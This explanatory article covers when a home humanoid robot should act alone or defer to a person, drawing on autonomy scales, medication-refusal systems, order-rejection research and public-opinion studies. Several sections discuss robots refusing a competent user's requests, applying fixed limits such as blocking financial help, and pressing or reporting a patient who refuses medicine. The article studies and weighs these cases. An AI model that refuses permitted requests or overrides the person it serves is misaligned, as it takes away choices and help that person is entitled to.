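# When a humanoid robot may decide for itself and when it must defer to a human

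## Acting, asking, handing over and stopping: the basic choices

A humanoid robot has a broadly human shape, usually with arms and a head, and moves on legs or wheels. It is also a service robot when it does useful tasks for people outside industrial production, at home or in commercial and public places. Several companies now build humanoids for private homes. A robot that can clear a table, carry medicine and open doors will have to choose many times a day between going ahead and deferring, which means leaving the decision to a human.

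In an invented example, an 82-year-old woman lives alone, and a humanoid robot helps her through the day. She is frail and walks with a frame, but she manages all her own affairs. One afternoon, while her daughter and six-year-old grandchild are visiting, four jobs come up: the table needs tidying, the woman wants a bath, her evening medicine is in another room, and someone rings the doorbell.

A robot clearing a table can decide for itself where to put the cups. If it puts one on the wrong shelf, someone can move it back, and answering a question about every cup would be more trouble than putting them away oneself. The robot can also move a grandchild's drawing or an opened letter from the tax office without doing any harm. But it should ask before throwing either away, even though it does the rest of the job alone, because nobody can undo that once the rubbish has gone.

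When running a bath, the robot may well judge the water temperature better than a person, because a thermometer is more accurate than touch. It can fill the tub and hold the temperature without help. But the woman decides whether to bathe at all, and helping her over the rim means touching her body. The robot should fill the tub, tell her the temperature, and wait for her permission before it touches her. If the grandchild climbs in while the hot tap is running, the robot should shut off the tap at once without asking anyone.

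Fetching medicine is easy, but a robot could confuse two similar white boxes, and a resident can't undo swallowing the wrong tablet. A doctor set the dose, and the resident decides whether to take it. Even if her daughter knows the boxes best, she may have no right to change either decision unless the resident or a court has given her that right. The robot can bring the box and read out the label. If the resident asks for a second evening dose an hour after the first, the robot should not simply fetch it.

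Opening the front door is mechanically simple, but deciding whom to let in is a social judgment. Shutting the door again doesn't remove a caller who has already come in. The resident decides who may enter. Most families would also let her daughter approve a plumber, but none would let a six-year-old do so. If the resident has fallen and a paramedic is ringing, however, waiting for her permission would be the worst thing the robot could do.

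### Six options

At each of these points the robot has six options. It can act, which means choosing an action and carrying it out without a human approving that particular action. It can act and report, which lets a person correct the result but not prevent it. It can ask and wait for an answer. A confirmation point is a step where the designers have decided in advance that the robot must always wait for an answer.

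The robot can also hand over control to a person, whereas asking leaves the work with it. The daughter might take the box out of its hand, or a remote operator, who sees through the robot's sensors and controls its body from elsewhere, might take over its arms. Handovers carry their own hazard because the operator's hand controls and the robot's arm are seldom in the same position at takeover, so the system has to align them before anything moves. The person taking over also has to work out what is going on.

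Stopping means breaking off the task and going to a safe state, in which the robot poses no unacceptable risk. A legged robot's safe state has to be designed, because simply cutting power to the motors could make the robot fall on someone.

Refusing differs from stopping because the robot declines an instruction, tells the person so, and may carry on with everything else. A robot that refuses to bring a second dose of medication puts its own judgement, or its maker's, ahead of the expressed wish of the person it serves. Although refusing can seem as cautious as asking or stopping, the robot has deferred only if it then passes the matter to someone else.

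Every option that involves waiting for a human also needs a fallback, which is what the robot does if no one answers in time. For example, the resident may be asleep and the daughter may be in the garden.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers describe the human's role with a metaphor from control theory, the loop. With a human in the loop, the robot cannot take a given action until a human approves it. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a human watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the robot acts without anyone approving or watching.

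The practical difference between having a human in the loop and on the loop is how the robot treats silence. Suppose the robot proposes a bath and the resident has dozed off in her chair. If she is in the loop, the robot takes her silence as a no and leaves the tub empty, but if she is on the loop, it takes her silence as a yes and fills the tub while she sleeps.

Being on the loop is also harder than it sounds. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described jobs that automation had been creating, in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Those operators were paid and worked at a console, whereas an 82-year-old resident who could in principle call out "stop" from the next room isn't really supervising the robot.

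The terms also don't specify which human is involved. A robot that waits for someone to approve an action by phone has a human in the loop, even if the grandchild is the one who approves it.

### What the scales of autonomy measure

Researchers have tried to be more exact than three positions allow. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, introduced the best-known scale, which has ten levels. The table lists them in the form that later became usual, with the bath as the example.

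| Level | Who does what | The bath |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human decides and does everything | She runs it herself |
| 2 | The machine lists all the options | Bath, shower, or a wash at the basin |
| 3 | The machine narrows them to a few | A bath now, or after supper |
| 4 | The machine suggests one | "A bath now?" She may choose otherwise |
| 5 | The machine acts if the human approves | It runs the bath once she agrees |
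| 6 | The machine acts unless the human vetoes in time | It runs the bath unless she objects within a minute |
| 7 | The machine acts, then always informs the human | It runs the bath and tells her |
| 8 | The machine acts, and informs the human if asked | It runs the bath and answers questions |
| 9 | The machine acts, and informs the human if it sees fit | It may or may not mention the bath |
| 10 | The machine decides everything and ignores the human | It runs baths when it chooses |

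The scale measures who chooses the action and how much the human learns about it. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most in a home, because the robot no longer needs the human's approval and acts unless the human objects. Roboticists still use the scale. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a systematic review, grades farm robots on a ten-point version of it for the stages of deciding and acting.

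That restriction to certain stages comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides the work a machine can take over into four stages, based on how people process information: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A machine can have a high level of automation in one stage and a low level in another. Here is one reasonable setting for the household.

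| Task | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Choosing | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying the table | Robot | Robot | Robot, but it asks before discarding | Robot |
| Running a bath | Robot | Robot | Resident | Robot fills the tub, then waits before touching her |
| Fetching medicine | Robot reads the label | Robot compares it with the prescription, a person checks | Doctor sets the dose, resident decides to take it | Robot carries the box, resident takes the tablet |
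| Opening the front door | Robot | Robot describes the caller, resident recognises him | Resident | Robot |

The stage a machine takes over also affects the people working with it. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested different divisions of labour in a simulated control task. When the machine selected among options, operators had less work and understood the situation better, but joint performance barely improved. When human and machine generated the options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone. Sharing every stage between human and machine is therefore not automatically the safe design. However, the participants worked at screens in a laboratory, so the results can only suggest what would happen between a frail woman and a robot in her kitchen.

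Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, built their scale specifically for robots. They define autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its surroundings, plan, and act towards a task-specific goal without external control. For each of their ten levels, they state whether the human, the robot or both sense, plan and act. The levels run from manual work and teleoperation, in which a human steers the robot from a distance, through several kinds of shared control to full autonomy. The difference between two of these kinds of shared control matters a good deal at home. Under shared control with human initiative, the person watches and steps in when something looks wrong, so the resident has to stay attentive. Under shared control with robot initiative, the robot works alone and calls for help when it runs into difficulty,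 so it has to recognise when it is in difficulty.

### Why one number for a whole robot fails

A level on these scales applies to one stage of a task, so neither a label such as "a level 7 robot" nor an average across stages can describe a whole machine. In the table of tasks and stages, the same robot perceives the caller on its own, proposes a plan, and then waits before it touches the handle.

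*Introducing Helix 02*, from the Californian manufacturer Figure, describes a humanoid's control system in three layers. The top layer interprets scenes and language and produces goals such as "Walk to the dishwasher and open it". The middle layer turns these goals into positions for every joint, and the bottom layer tracks those positions about a thousand times a second or faster. No human could approve anything at that rate. The robot can only ask for confirmation near the top, where the steps are few and a sentence can describe them. Below that it always acts by itself, so "human in the loop" can apply only to some of a humanoid's decisions.

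Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed two decades of research and found that when researchers were precise about autonomy, they mostly meant a one-dimensional scale of human involvement. They cite the scale of Beer and colleagues as an example, which is a little unfair because that framework separates sensing, planning and acting, though it does rank the combinations in a single line. They also argue that findings can't be compared when studies use different meanings of autonomy. If people hesitate to approach a robot, researchers in one study might blame the loss of control and those in another the robot's threatening intelligence, but both would report an effect of "autonomy". Kim and colleagues instead propose six forms of autonomy. Some concern what the robot and human each do while the robot is running, one concerns human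 involvement beforehand, and two concern how autonomous the robot appears in mind and body.

Others have reached similar conclusions from practice. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a systematic review of robots that help people through social interaction, looks at which sensing and action functions researchers automate and which they leave to a person. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes an assistive kitchen system that lets the user set the level of autonomy. At the lowest setting, she steers the robot with her eyes and issues each action through a cap that reads brain signals. At the middle setting, she picks a landmark and the robot finds its own way there. At the highest, she chooses only the food or drink. So the same robot has three correct levels of autonomy, one for each setting.

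A number also does not distinguish between doing a task unaided and deciding that the task should be done. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* separates self-sufficiency, the ability to perform a task without outside help, from self-directedness, the ability to choose one's own goals. A robot that can run a bath without help is self-sufficient at that task, but that does not mean it should decide when the resident bathes. For clinical robots, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting what the machine can do separately from who sets goals, approves high-risk actions, overrides the system and remains accountable. The same separation would suit home robots.

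### Four reasons to defer

If the right setting changes from step to step, there must be a way to choose it. There are four separate reasons for a robot to leave a decision to a human.

The robot may be wrong. This is the reason engineers know best, and it fits a small calculation. Let $p_r$ be the chance of a mistake if the robot acts alone, $p_h$ the chance of a mistake if it asks first, $L$ the harm that a mistake does, and $c$ the cost of asking, in delay and annoyance. Asking is worthwhile when

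$$(p_r - p_h) \times L > c$$

Suppose the robot picks the wrong box of tablets in 2% of attempts, but only 0.5% when the daughter checks. Asking her then reduces the risk by 1.5 percentage points. That is worth an interruption if the mistake could lead to a double dose of heart medicine, but not if it would only leave a cup in the wrong place. If the human knows no better than the robot, $p_r$ and $p_h$ in the formula are equal, and asking takes time without reducing the risk.

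Whether harm can be undone matters apart from its size. Parasuraman and colleagues list the severity of an action's consequences among their criteria for choosing a level of automation, and a large $L$ captures part of this. But a loss can be permanent even when $L$ is small in money terms. The grandchild's drawing has no monetary value, yet it cannot be restored once it is pulp. Permanence rules out acting first and reporting afterwards, because the report comes too late to be of use.

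The formula has no term for authority, which is a person's entitlement to decide a matter, as distinct from skill at deciding it. A robot that could predict with 99% accuracy whom the resident would admit would make very few mistakes at the door, but it would still be deciding who enters her home, and that decision belongs to her. Counting being overruled as a harm and adding it to $L$ would not solve this, because a robot with good enough predictions would still never need to consult her. Permission in advance is a better way to spare her constant questions. If she has told the robot always to let her daughter in, it can open the door without asking and still respect her authority.

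One reason for a robot to defer to a human is that someone must answer for the result. A robot cannot apologise in any way that counts, pay damages or lose a professional licence. A nurse who approves a step can explain it afterwards and bear the consequences. But accountability justifies deferral only if the person had the information and the time to say no. Otherwise, the person can become a scapegoat. For example, a daughter who taps "approve" on her phone in a supermarket, based on a blurred picture, takes the blame without having made much of a decision.

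A robot may need to defer because it is unsure or because it lacks the authority to decide, and these reasons often require it to ask different people. If it is unsure what a label says, it can ask anyone who can read it, such as the daughter. Decisions about the front door belong to the resident, even if her eyesight is poor. As robots improve, they will be unsure less often, but even a robot that never misread a label would have no authority to change a prescription.

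Deferring to a human has drawbacks. Each question interrupts someone, and people who are asked many trivial questions stop reading them. Delay can also be dangerous, as when a paramedic is at the door and the robot waits for permission to open it.

### What humanoids can do in homes in late 2026

How much the risk of error matters depends on how capable robots are, and they have improved quickly. In September 2025, roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges for humanoids that started with a round doorknob and ended with tasks such as unlocking a door with a key. He had thought home robots were 15 years away. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, robots were passing his tests within months.

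Makers' own demonstrations now cover at least part of most jobs in the example household. Figure's humanoid has completed a four-minute dishwasher task without human intervention. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* shows it clearing up scattered objects and handling soft items, such as towels, that change shape in its hands. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two of the robots reset a bedroom together in two minutes. The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’* reports that a Chinese humanoid at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026 stopped hanging laundry to collect a package at the door, then went back to the laundry. Figure's robot has also taken a single pill out of a medication box, using fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. This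 dexterity is impressive, but it doesn't ensure that the pill is the right one.

Success rates in tests are more telling than demonstrations, which show what a robot has done at least once. On 17 September 2026, Figure published tests of its robots tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had not trained in. The robots completed 56% of the trials, against 9% for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Figure ran the tests itself, on chores for which it had trained the robots elsewhere, but it was strict in counting only whole tasks as successes. If each chore succeeded independently 56% of the time, a robot would complete three in a row about 18% of the time.

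*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a higher failure rate from Stanford's AI Index, with robots failing roughly 88% of household tasks. That figure is older, from April, but the two results don't establish a trend because the tasks differ. Neither rate shows how the failures happened. A robot that stops at a half-made bed and calls for help has failed, as has one that drops a glass and carries on, but only the second endangers the resident.

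Epoch AI, a research institute, judged in February 2026 that the main bottleneck was transfer to new settings, and that nobody should assume robots can do this unless a demonstration explicitly shows it. Robots were also typically three to ten times slower than people. Epoch AI does not regard this as decisive, because a slow robot can work while its owner is out. But that means a slow robot is most useful when nobody is at home to answer its questions. One manufacturer, 1X, partly addresses this with remote supervision. Its NEO humanoid comes with basic autonomy, and owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar tasks.

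### Standards and laws

Manufacturers settle these questions together with standards bodies and lawmakers. A standard is a document that sets out agreed technical requirements and ways to test them. Committees of specialists, many from the industry concerned, write it for a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Following a standard is usually voluntary, though buyers and insurers may require it. A law comes from a legislature or government and binds everyone it covers. Authorities can enforce it with fines or by taking a product off the market, and courts can award damages.

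Laws and standards often work together. A law may state a general duty, such as making products safe, and accept compliance with a particular standard as evidence that the maker has met it. A court may consult a standard when it judges whether a manufacturer took reasonable care, even if no statute mentions it. Some governments, including China's, also issue mandatory standards, which have legal force.

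A standard can specify how hard the robot's arm may press against the resident and how the robot must behave when someone hits the stop button, but it cannot entitle the daughter to decide about her mother's medicine, because that depends on the law of consent and guardianship. If the robot opens the door to a thief, a certificate of compliance may help the manufacturer's defence, but the law determines who pays.

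## A care robot and a patient who refuses medicine

At eight in the evening, the robot in the example household brings the resident her heart tablet, and she refuses it. She is frail, but she knows what the tablet is for and what could happen if she skips it. *Blurred lines*, a study of autonomy in home-based care, reports that staff named patients refusing or resisting care as their most common ethical challenge. Some refusals carried little risk, but when a patient's condition was critical or unclear, staff had to wonder whether they were failing as health workers by respecting the patient's wishes.

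When a resident refuses a tablet, the robot can accept the refusal and put the tablet away. It can remind her later, which still leaves the decision with her as long as the reminders are few. It can tell a nurse or her daughter, which looks like deferral because a human takes over, but the resident may feel that the robot has bypassed her. Or it can pressure her by arguing, warning her or asking repeatedly. Pressuring her is paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice for her own good, even if the robot is right about the tablet.

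The robot may well be right about the medicine, and could know its risks better than the patient's doctor does. But she may be refusing because the tablet makes her dizzy, and knowledge of pharmacology can't settle how much dizziness she should put up with for a lower risk of a stroke. She has the authority to decide that, even though the robot knows more about the drug.

### A reminder system with three duties

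In *Robot Be Good* (2010), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson describe a robot that handles a patient's refusal to take medicine. They programmed Nao, a humanoid from the French company Aldebaran Robotics, to walk to a patient, bring the medication, talk to her and e-mail an overseer, typically a physician. They assume that the patient is a competent adult.

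The robot has to balance three duties: to prevent the harm a missed dose could cause, to secure the benefit of taking it, and to respect the patient's autonomy. Philosophers call these prima facie duties because each normally binds, but another can override it. Reminding the patient too often, or notifying the overseer too soon, violates the duty to respect her autonomy.

A list of duties doesn't settle what to do when the duties conflict, so the Andersons had a program learn this from examples. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, they explain that they chose a type of dilemma on which ethicists have clear intuitions. Each example includes two actions, a score for how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, and which action is right. The algorithm looks for a rule that fits all the examples.

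Two invented examples show how this works. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic and will become ill without it. Notifying the doctor scores +1 for preventing harm, +1 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, while accepting the refusal scores −1, −1 and +1. Notifying therefore scores 2 higher on both harm and benefit, and 2 lower on autonomy. The ethicists choose to notify. Another patient refuses a tablet that would only make her more comfortable. The differences in benefit and autonomy are the same, but neither action affects harm. The ethicists accept her refusal. Since the examples differ only in harm, the algorithm can infer that preventing harm justifies this much intrusion on autonomy and that a moderate gain in comfort does not.

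The program learned a principle of the same form from its real examples. The robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. So a risk of harm is enough to justify a challenge, but a lost benefit has to be large. The program learns while the designers are writing the software, and the principle stays fixed once the robot is in use.

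For each medication, the overseer gives the robot five pieces of information: when the patient should take it, the most harm that missing it could do, how long that harm takes to develop, the most good the medication could do, and how long before that good is lost. The robot uses these to work out how far it is satisfying or violating each duty as time passes. It reminds the patient once the principle favours a reminder over silence. It notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

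The Andersons later extended the system with *GENETH*, a program that infers the duties themselves from ethicists' judgements. If the preferred action has a feature that the rejected one lacks, the program infers a duty to maximise that feature. If only the rejected action has the feature, it infers a duty to minimise it. In slides hosted by Internet2 (2017), the Andersons score six actions against seven duties, including keeping commitments and staying ready for work. In the situation shown, a reminder does not reduce the patient's autonomy, a warning reduces it by one point and notifying someone reduces it by two. So they too treat telling a third party as a greater intrusion than warning the patient herself.

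The slides also show that the principle does more than add up points. Reminding the patient, looking for another task and recharging each total −1 in that situation, so simple addition would leave a tie, but the principle selects the reminder.

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) ran a version of the system on a simulated and a real eldercare robot. They argue that people agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. Where ethicists disagree, Anderson and Anderson hold that a machine should not decide by itself. They evaluate such systems with a comparative moral Turing test, which CogSci Summaries outlines. Judges compare a human's decision with a machine's, and the machine passes if they don't pick it as the less moral one significantly more often than the human. Passing would show that judges find the machine's decisions acceptable, but not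 that patients are healthier or feel respected.

### One refused dose, hour by hour

The resident's heart tablet is a useful example of how the timing works. The five inputs and the order of steps come from the Andersons' system, but the numbers and the assumption that harm grows at a constant rate are illustrative.

Suppose the tablet is due at 20:00. The doctor rates the worst harm from missing it at 2, on a scale from 0 to 2, and expects that harm to take eight hours to develop. If $H$ is the worst harm, $T$ the hours it takes and $t$ the hours since the dose was due, the level of harm is

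$$h(t) = H \times \frac{t}{T} = 2 \times \frac{t}{8}$$

In this example, the robot reminds her when $h$ reaches 0.5 and notifies the doctor when it reaches 1. The threshold for a reminder is lower because a reminder intrudes less. Harm reaches 0.5 after two hours and 1 after four, so she gets a reminder at 22:00 and the doctor gets an e-mail at midnight. Benefit works the same way, but its threshold is higher because only a severe loss counts. To keep the calculation short, we assume that benefit never reaches its threshold.

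| Refused at 20:00 | Worst harm | Hours to develop | Reminder | Doctor notified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tablet | 2 | 8 | 22:00 | 00:00 |
| Tablet that is dangerous to miss | 2 | 2 | 20:30 | 21:00 |
| Vitamin tablet | 0 | – | Never | Never |

The robot drops the matter if she refuses the vitamin, but if she refuses the tablet that is dangerous to miss, it waits only an hour before bringing in someone else. This difference seems about right, because a robot that reacted the same way to every refusal would either pester patients about minor medicines or fail to get help when missing a dose is dangerous.

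The Andersons describe no further step if nobody reads the midnight e-mail, so a real product would need a fallback, such as phoning an out-of-hours nurse. The robot should also tell the resident at 22:00 that it will contact the doctor at midnight. She might then take the tablet, or explain to the doctor herself why she won't.

A more serious weakness is that all five inputs come from the overseer. The patient's only contribution is to refuse. If she says the tablet made her faint yesterday, the robot has no input for that, although a nurse would treat it as the most important fact of the evening. The doctor's ratings also determine how long the robot accepts her refusal. If he rates every harm at 2 to be safe, the robot becomes insistent instead of respectful, even though its ethical principle hasn't changed.

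### Should the robot always defer to the user?

A simpler design would avoid these problems by always doing what the user decides. The argument for it runs as follows.

1. A competent adult has authority over what happens to her own body, including the authority to choose badly.
2. A robot has no authority of its own. It can only exercise authority that it has on loan from a person, such as a doctor or a relative.
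3. Nobody else has authority over a competent adult's body, so nobody can lend it to the robot.
4. Anyone or anything without authority over a decision should leave it to the person who has it.
5. Therefore the robot should always defer to its user.

The second premise makes the argument stronger for robots than for nurses, because a nurse who overrides a patient can cite a professional duty and answer for the result. Someone who shares the Andersons' view would challenge the fourth premise, because on that view respect for autonomy is one duty among several, and a serious harm can outweigh it. A defender could answer that e-mailing the doctor doesn't force the patient to take the tablet. If she agreed to such messages when she accepted the robot, they don't go against her authority.

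However, the conclusion covers any user and any decision, while the premises concern only a competent adult's decisions about her own body.

**Impaired capacity.** Suppose the resident has dementia. She asks what the tablet is for, and asks again a minute after the robot tells her. Then she refuses it because she has "already had it", though the box is still full. In medicine and law, capacity is the ability to understand the relevant information, keep it in mind, weigh it up and communicate a choice. If she lacks capacity for this decision, her refusal doesn't have the authority described in the first premise.

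The defender can reply that this objection gives robots too much room. A diagnosis of dementia doesn't remove capacity for every decision, and a person may have capacity in the morning and lose it by evening. A designer might also be tempted to treat refusal as a symptom, so that the resident counts as competent only when she agrees. Many people fall between clear capacity and clear incapacity. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* reports that mild cognitive impairment, a decline beyond what is normal for someone's age, affects nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over.

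The robot should notice signs of confusion but leave it to a nurse or doctor to assess whether the patient has the capacity to refuse. It should put the tablet away safely and tell one of them what it observed. If nobody answers, it can calmly offer the tablet again later, but it still shouldn't trick her into swallowing it.

Refusing medicine can endanger other people, as it might if the tablet treats tuberculosis and a grandchild is coming to stay. The resident's authority over her own body doesn't extend to the child's, so the first premise no longer settles the matter. But that doesn't mean the robot may insist on the dose. It can tell the clinician in charge of her treatment, who knows whether she is infectious and what public health law allows. The danger must also be real. A worried daughter has a reason to talk to her mother, but her worry doesn't give the robot a reason to overrule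 the resident.

"The user" may be the person the robot looks after, the person who paid for it or whoever is speaking, and these people may want different things. The daughter may order the robot to keep pressing her mother until she takes the tablet. The daughter may be right about the medicine, and she may have bought the robot.

Many people think it matters who bought the robot. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, that drew 325 responses. The poll described Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who can't fetch things for herself and whose doctor has advised her to stop drinking. More than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should bring her a drink at least some of the time if she owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else owned it. Yet when asked directly whether ownership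 should matter, respondents split evenly. These intuitions are a poor guide here, because a daughter who buys her mother a wheelchair doesn't get to decide where her mother goes.

The defender of the argument can therefore say that "user" should mean the person whose body or home is at stake. The robot can still pass on the daughter's message, for instance that she is worried and hopes her mother will reconsider. Passing it on once respects both women, but repeating it every ten minutes would enforce the daughter's order. The daughter's position changes if her mother has lost capacity and the law has given the daughter power to decide for her. The robot also needs the mother's permission before telling the daughter about a missed dose, because the mother's medical information is her own to share.

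The six-year-old is an easier case. He has no authority to order the robot to give Grandma two tablets or to leave her alone. But the robot still has to treat what he says as evidence, so if he tells it that Grandma has fallen in the bathroom, it should go at once.

The resident refused her tablet at eight. At ten she is lying on the kitchen floor and doesn't respond when the robot speaks to her. A robot that only followed her last instruction would put the tablet away and leave her without help.

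The defender has a good reply here: the robot has no decision to defer to, because she refused only a tablet, not help after a collapse. The robot should call the emergency services, then her daughter, and open the door when the crew arrives. If the first call fails, it should keep trying and work down its list of contacts. It should tell the crew that she missed her dose, but it should not give her the tablet now, because an unconscious person can choke on it. If she has signed a document refusing certain treatments, the robot can tell the crew where it is, but the crew should judge whether it applies.

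The decision is harder if she is awake on the floor and tells the robot not to call anyone. A competent adult may refuse an ambulance, but she may have injured her head in the fall, so her competence is in doubt. The robot could ask her simple questions and check again after a few minutes. She could also tell the robot in advance, while she is well, to ring her daughter whenever she has been on the floor for ten minutes, whatever she says at the time. Following that instruction respects her authority, even though it overrides what she wants at that moment.

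These objections show that the robot sometimes has to find someone other than the user who has authority, not that it has authority of its own. The rule "always defer to the user" doesn't include a way to find that person.

The argument also establishes less about requests than it seems to. Authority over one's own body includes a right to refuse a tablet, but it doesn't obviously include a right to have a robot fetch a double dose. Someone could therefore hold that the robot must accept every competent refusal but may turn down some orders. This position is harder to accept in Emma's case because she can't reach the bottle herself, so a robot that declines to bring it has the same effect as a lock on the cupboard. A robot's refusal to help becomes more like a prohibition as the person depends on it more.

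### Accepting or rejecting an order

In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz present a mechanism they built at Tufts University for deciding which orders a robot should reject. It draws on what linguists call felicity conditions. According to EEJournal's *Researchers teaching robots how to best reject orders from humans*, these concern whether someone understands a request and can carry it out, beyond knowing what its words mean. The robot checks five conditions before it accepts an order. The table applies them to the daughter's order that it make her mother take the tablet.

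| Condition | What the robot checks | The daughter's order |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does it know how to do this? | Yes, it can bring the tablet and talk |
| Capacity | Is it physically able to? | Yes |
| Timing | Can it do this now, given its other goals? | Yes, unless something more urgent comes up |
| Social role | Does its relationship to the speaker oblige it to obey? | No, unless she may legally decide for her mother |
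| Permissibility | Would obeying break a rule? | Yes, if it means pressing a competent adult |

Separating the conditions lets the robot explain why it is refusing. If a box is blocking the medicine cupboard, someone can move it. If the person giving the instruction lacks the authority to give it, the robot should ask the resident.

In the best-known demonstration, a small humanoid stands on a table. It sits and stands up when a person tells it to. When he tells it to walk forward, it declines because there is no support ahead. He repeats the order, and it objects that walking forward is unsafe. Then he promises to catch it, which removes its reason for refusing, and it walks off the edge into his hands.

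IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* describes another demonstration, in which the robot ignores an order that would lead it to harm itself. Its response depends on the speaker's social relationship to it. Of the five conditions, social role is the one that distinguishes the resident from her grandchild, so the same order can be valid from her but not from him.

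The scene on the table also exposes a weakness, because the robot could not know whether the man would really catch it. A grandchild who says the doctor has allowed a second tablet gives the same kind of assurance. A medicine robot would have to check the claim with the doctor and decline to give the tablet until it had an answer. Briggs and Scheutz call their system initial work and show it in a simple scenario, so the demonstrations don't show how well it would handle a family argument. Briggs makes a modest case for the research in Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, where the pressing concern is that machines with rudimentary language skills may accidentally harm people or property.

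A maker can also build in a refusal, so the robot doesn't have to decide. *Building a Companion* (2026), a preprint on the social robot ElliQ, reports that the robot tracks a user's medications by itself and can notify a caregiver if the user isn't feeling well. It can't access financial data, even if the user asks. ElliQ looks like a desk lamp and has no arms to bring anyone medicine, but it combines two features of the refusal case, notifying a third party and turning down a request. A fixed limit like the one on financial data is easy to understand and hard to talk the robot out of, but it also applies to a competent user who wants help with her bank statement.

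### How people judge a robot that overrides a refusal

Psychologists have tested public opinion on these choices with vignettes, short stories that differ only in the details under study. The vignettes in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, are set in 2035. A patient refuses medication, and a doctor has ordered the nurse, either a human or a robot, to make sure the patient takes it. The nurse then medicates the patient by force or disobeys. Participants rated the decision on a seven-point scale.

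In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a Finnish library approved more of nurses who respected the patient's refusal than of nurses who used force. They rated human and robot nurses similarly for respecting the refusal, but rated the robot almost a point lower than the human for using force. The researchers then tried to eliminate this gap.

- With 981 online participants, they described the nurse as either competent or incompetent. People still judged the robot more harshly for using force, by about 0.6 points.
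- With 268 library visitors, they had the patient either survive or die the next day. A death lowered approval of whatever the nurse had done, but the robot that used force still came off worst.
- With 500 online participants, they replaced the human doctor with an AI in half of the stories. The gap remained, and people most approved of disobedience when a robot nurse disobeyed an AI doctor.

The results are impressively consistent, but the story makes it easier to side with the patient because, as far as the nurse knows, the medication isn't absolutely necessary. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about doses that are dangerous to miss. Laakasuo and colleagues cite survey evidence that people's views of a care robot vary with how ill the patient is and with what the robot does, from repeating a request to administering the medicine by force.

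In *Ethics 4.0*, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) removed the use of force from the scenario. They told 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, about a home-care patient with no cognitive problems who refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. A nurse or robot explains why the medicine matters, then either respects her decision or tells her that she will have to take it.

| Average rating out of 7 | Respected the refusal | Did not accept it |
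|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Participants again preferred to respect the patient's refusal, but they no longer judged the robot more harshly than the human for overriding it. Soares and colleagues changed several things at once, including the countries, so it is unclear which change explains the different result. The most likely explanation is that people object more to a machine using force on a patient than to a machine being bossy.

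People also rated the agent that overrode the patient as much colder, but slightly more competent and trustworthy. A manufacturer that tuned its robot to score well on trust might therefore make it more paternalistic, even though people found overriding the patient less acceptable.

Participants also held the robot less responsible (3.30) than the human (4.44). Care home residents are the people most likely to live with such a robot. Laakasuo and colleagues interviewed 30 of them in Finland, aged 69 to 97, about the story in which the robot uses force. Most reacted with aversion and fear, mainly at the patient's loss of autonomy. Some forgot that the story involved a robot. Residents who still managed most of their daily lives felt more threatened than those who needed the most care.

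They disagreed about whether a human nurse would be better. Some thought a human would be worse, because she would know that she was violating the patient's wishes. Many others pointed out that one could at least ask a human nurse for her reasons. A 73-year-old woman said the nurse could also go back to the doctor and find out what the order meant. A robot could partly answer that objection by phoning the doctor who prescribed the tablet and letting the resident talk to him directly.

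## ISO 13482: the safety standard for service robots

The Finnish care home residents cared about whether a robot would respect a patient's wishes, but engineers preparing a robot for sale usually start with whether it could injure her. Their main reference is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*, was the first safety standard for service robots. Until then, ISO's only safety standard for robots covered industrial machines, which usually work behind guards, whereas a home robot has to move among people and sometimes touch them.

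The standard defines a personal care robot as a non-medical service robot that directly improves people's quality of life. Its requirements concentrate on three types. Mobile servant robots move around to handle objects or exchange information, physical assistant robots support a person's own movements, and person carrier robots transport people. A humanoid can belong to more than one type, such as a mobile servant when it clears the table and a physical assistant when it helps someone into the bath. *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots*, a consumer leaflet from the British standards body BSI, lists fetching drinks, opening doors and helping people in and out of the bath among the jobs such robots can do.

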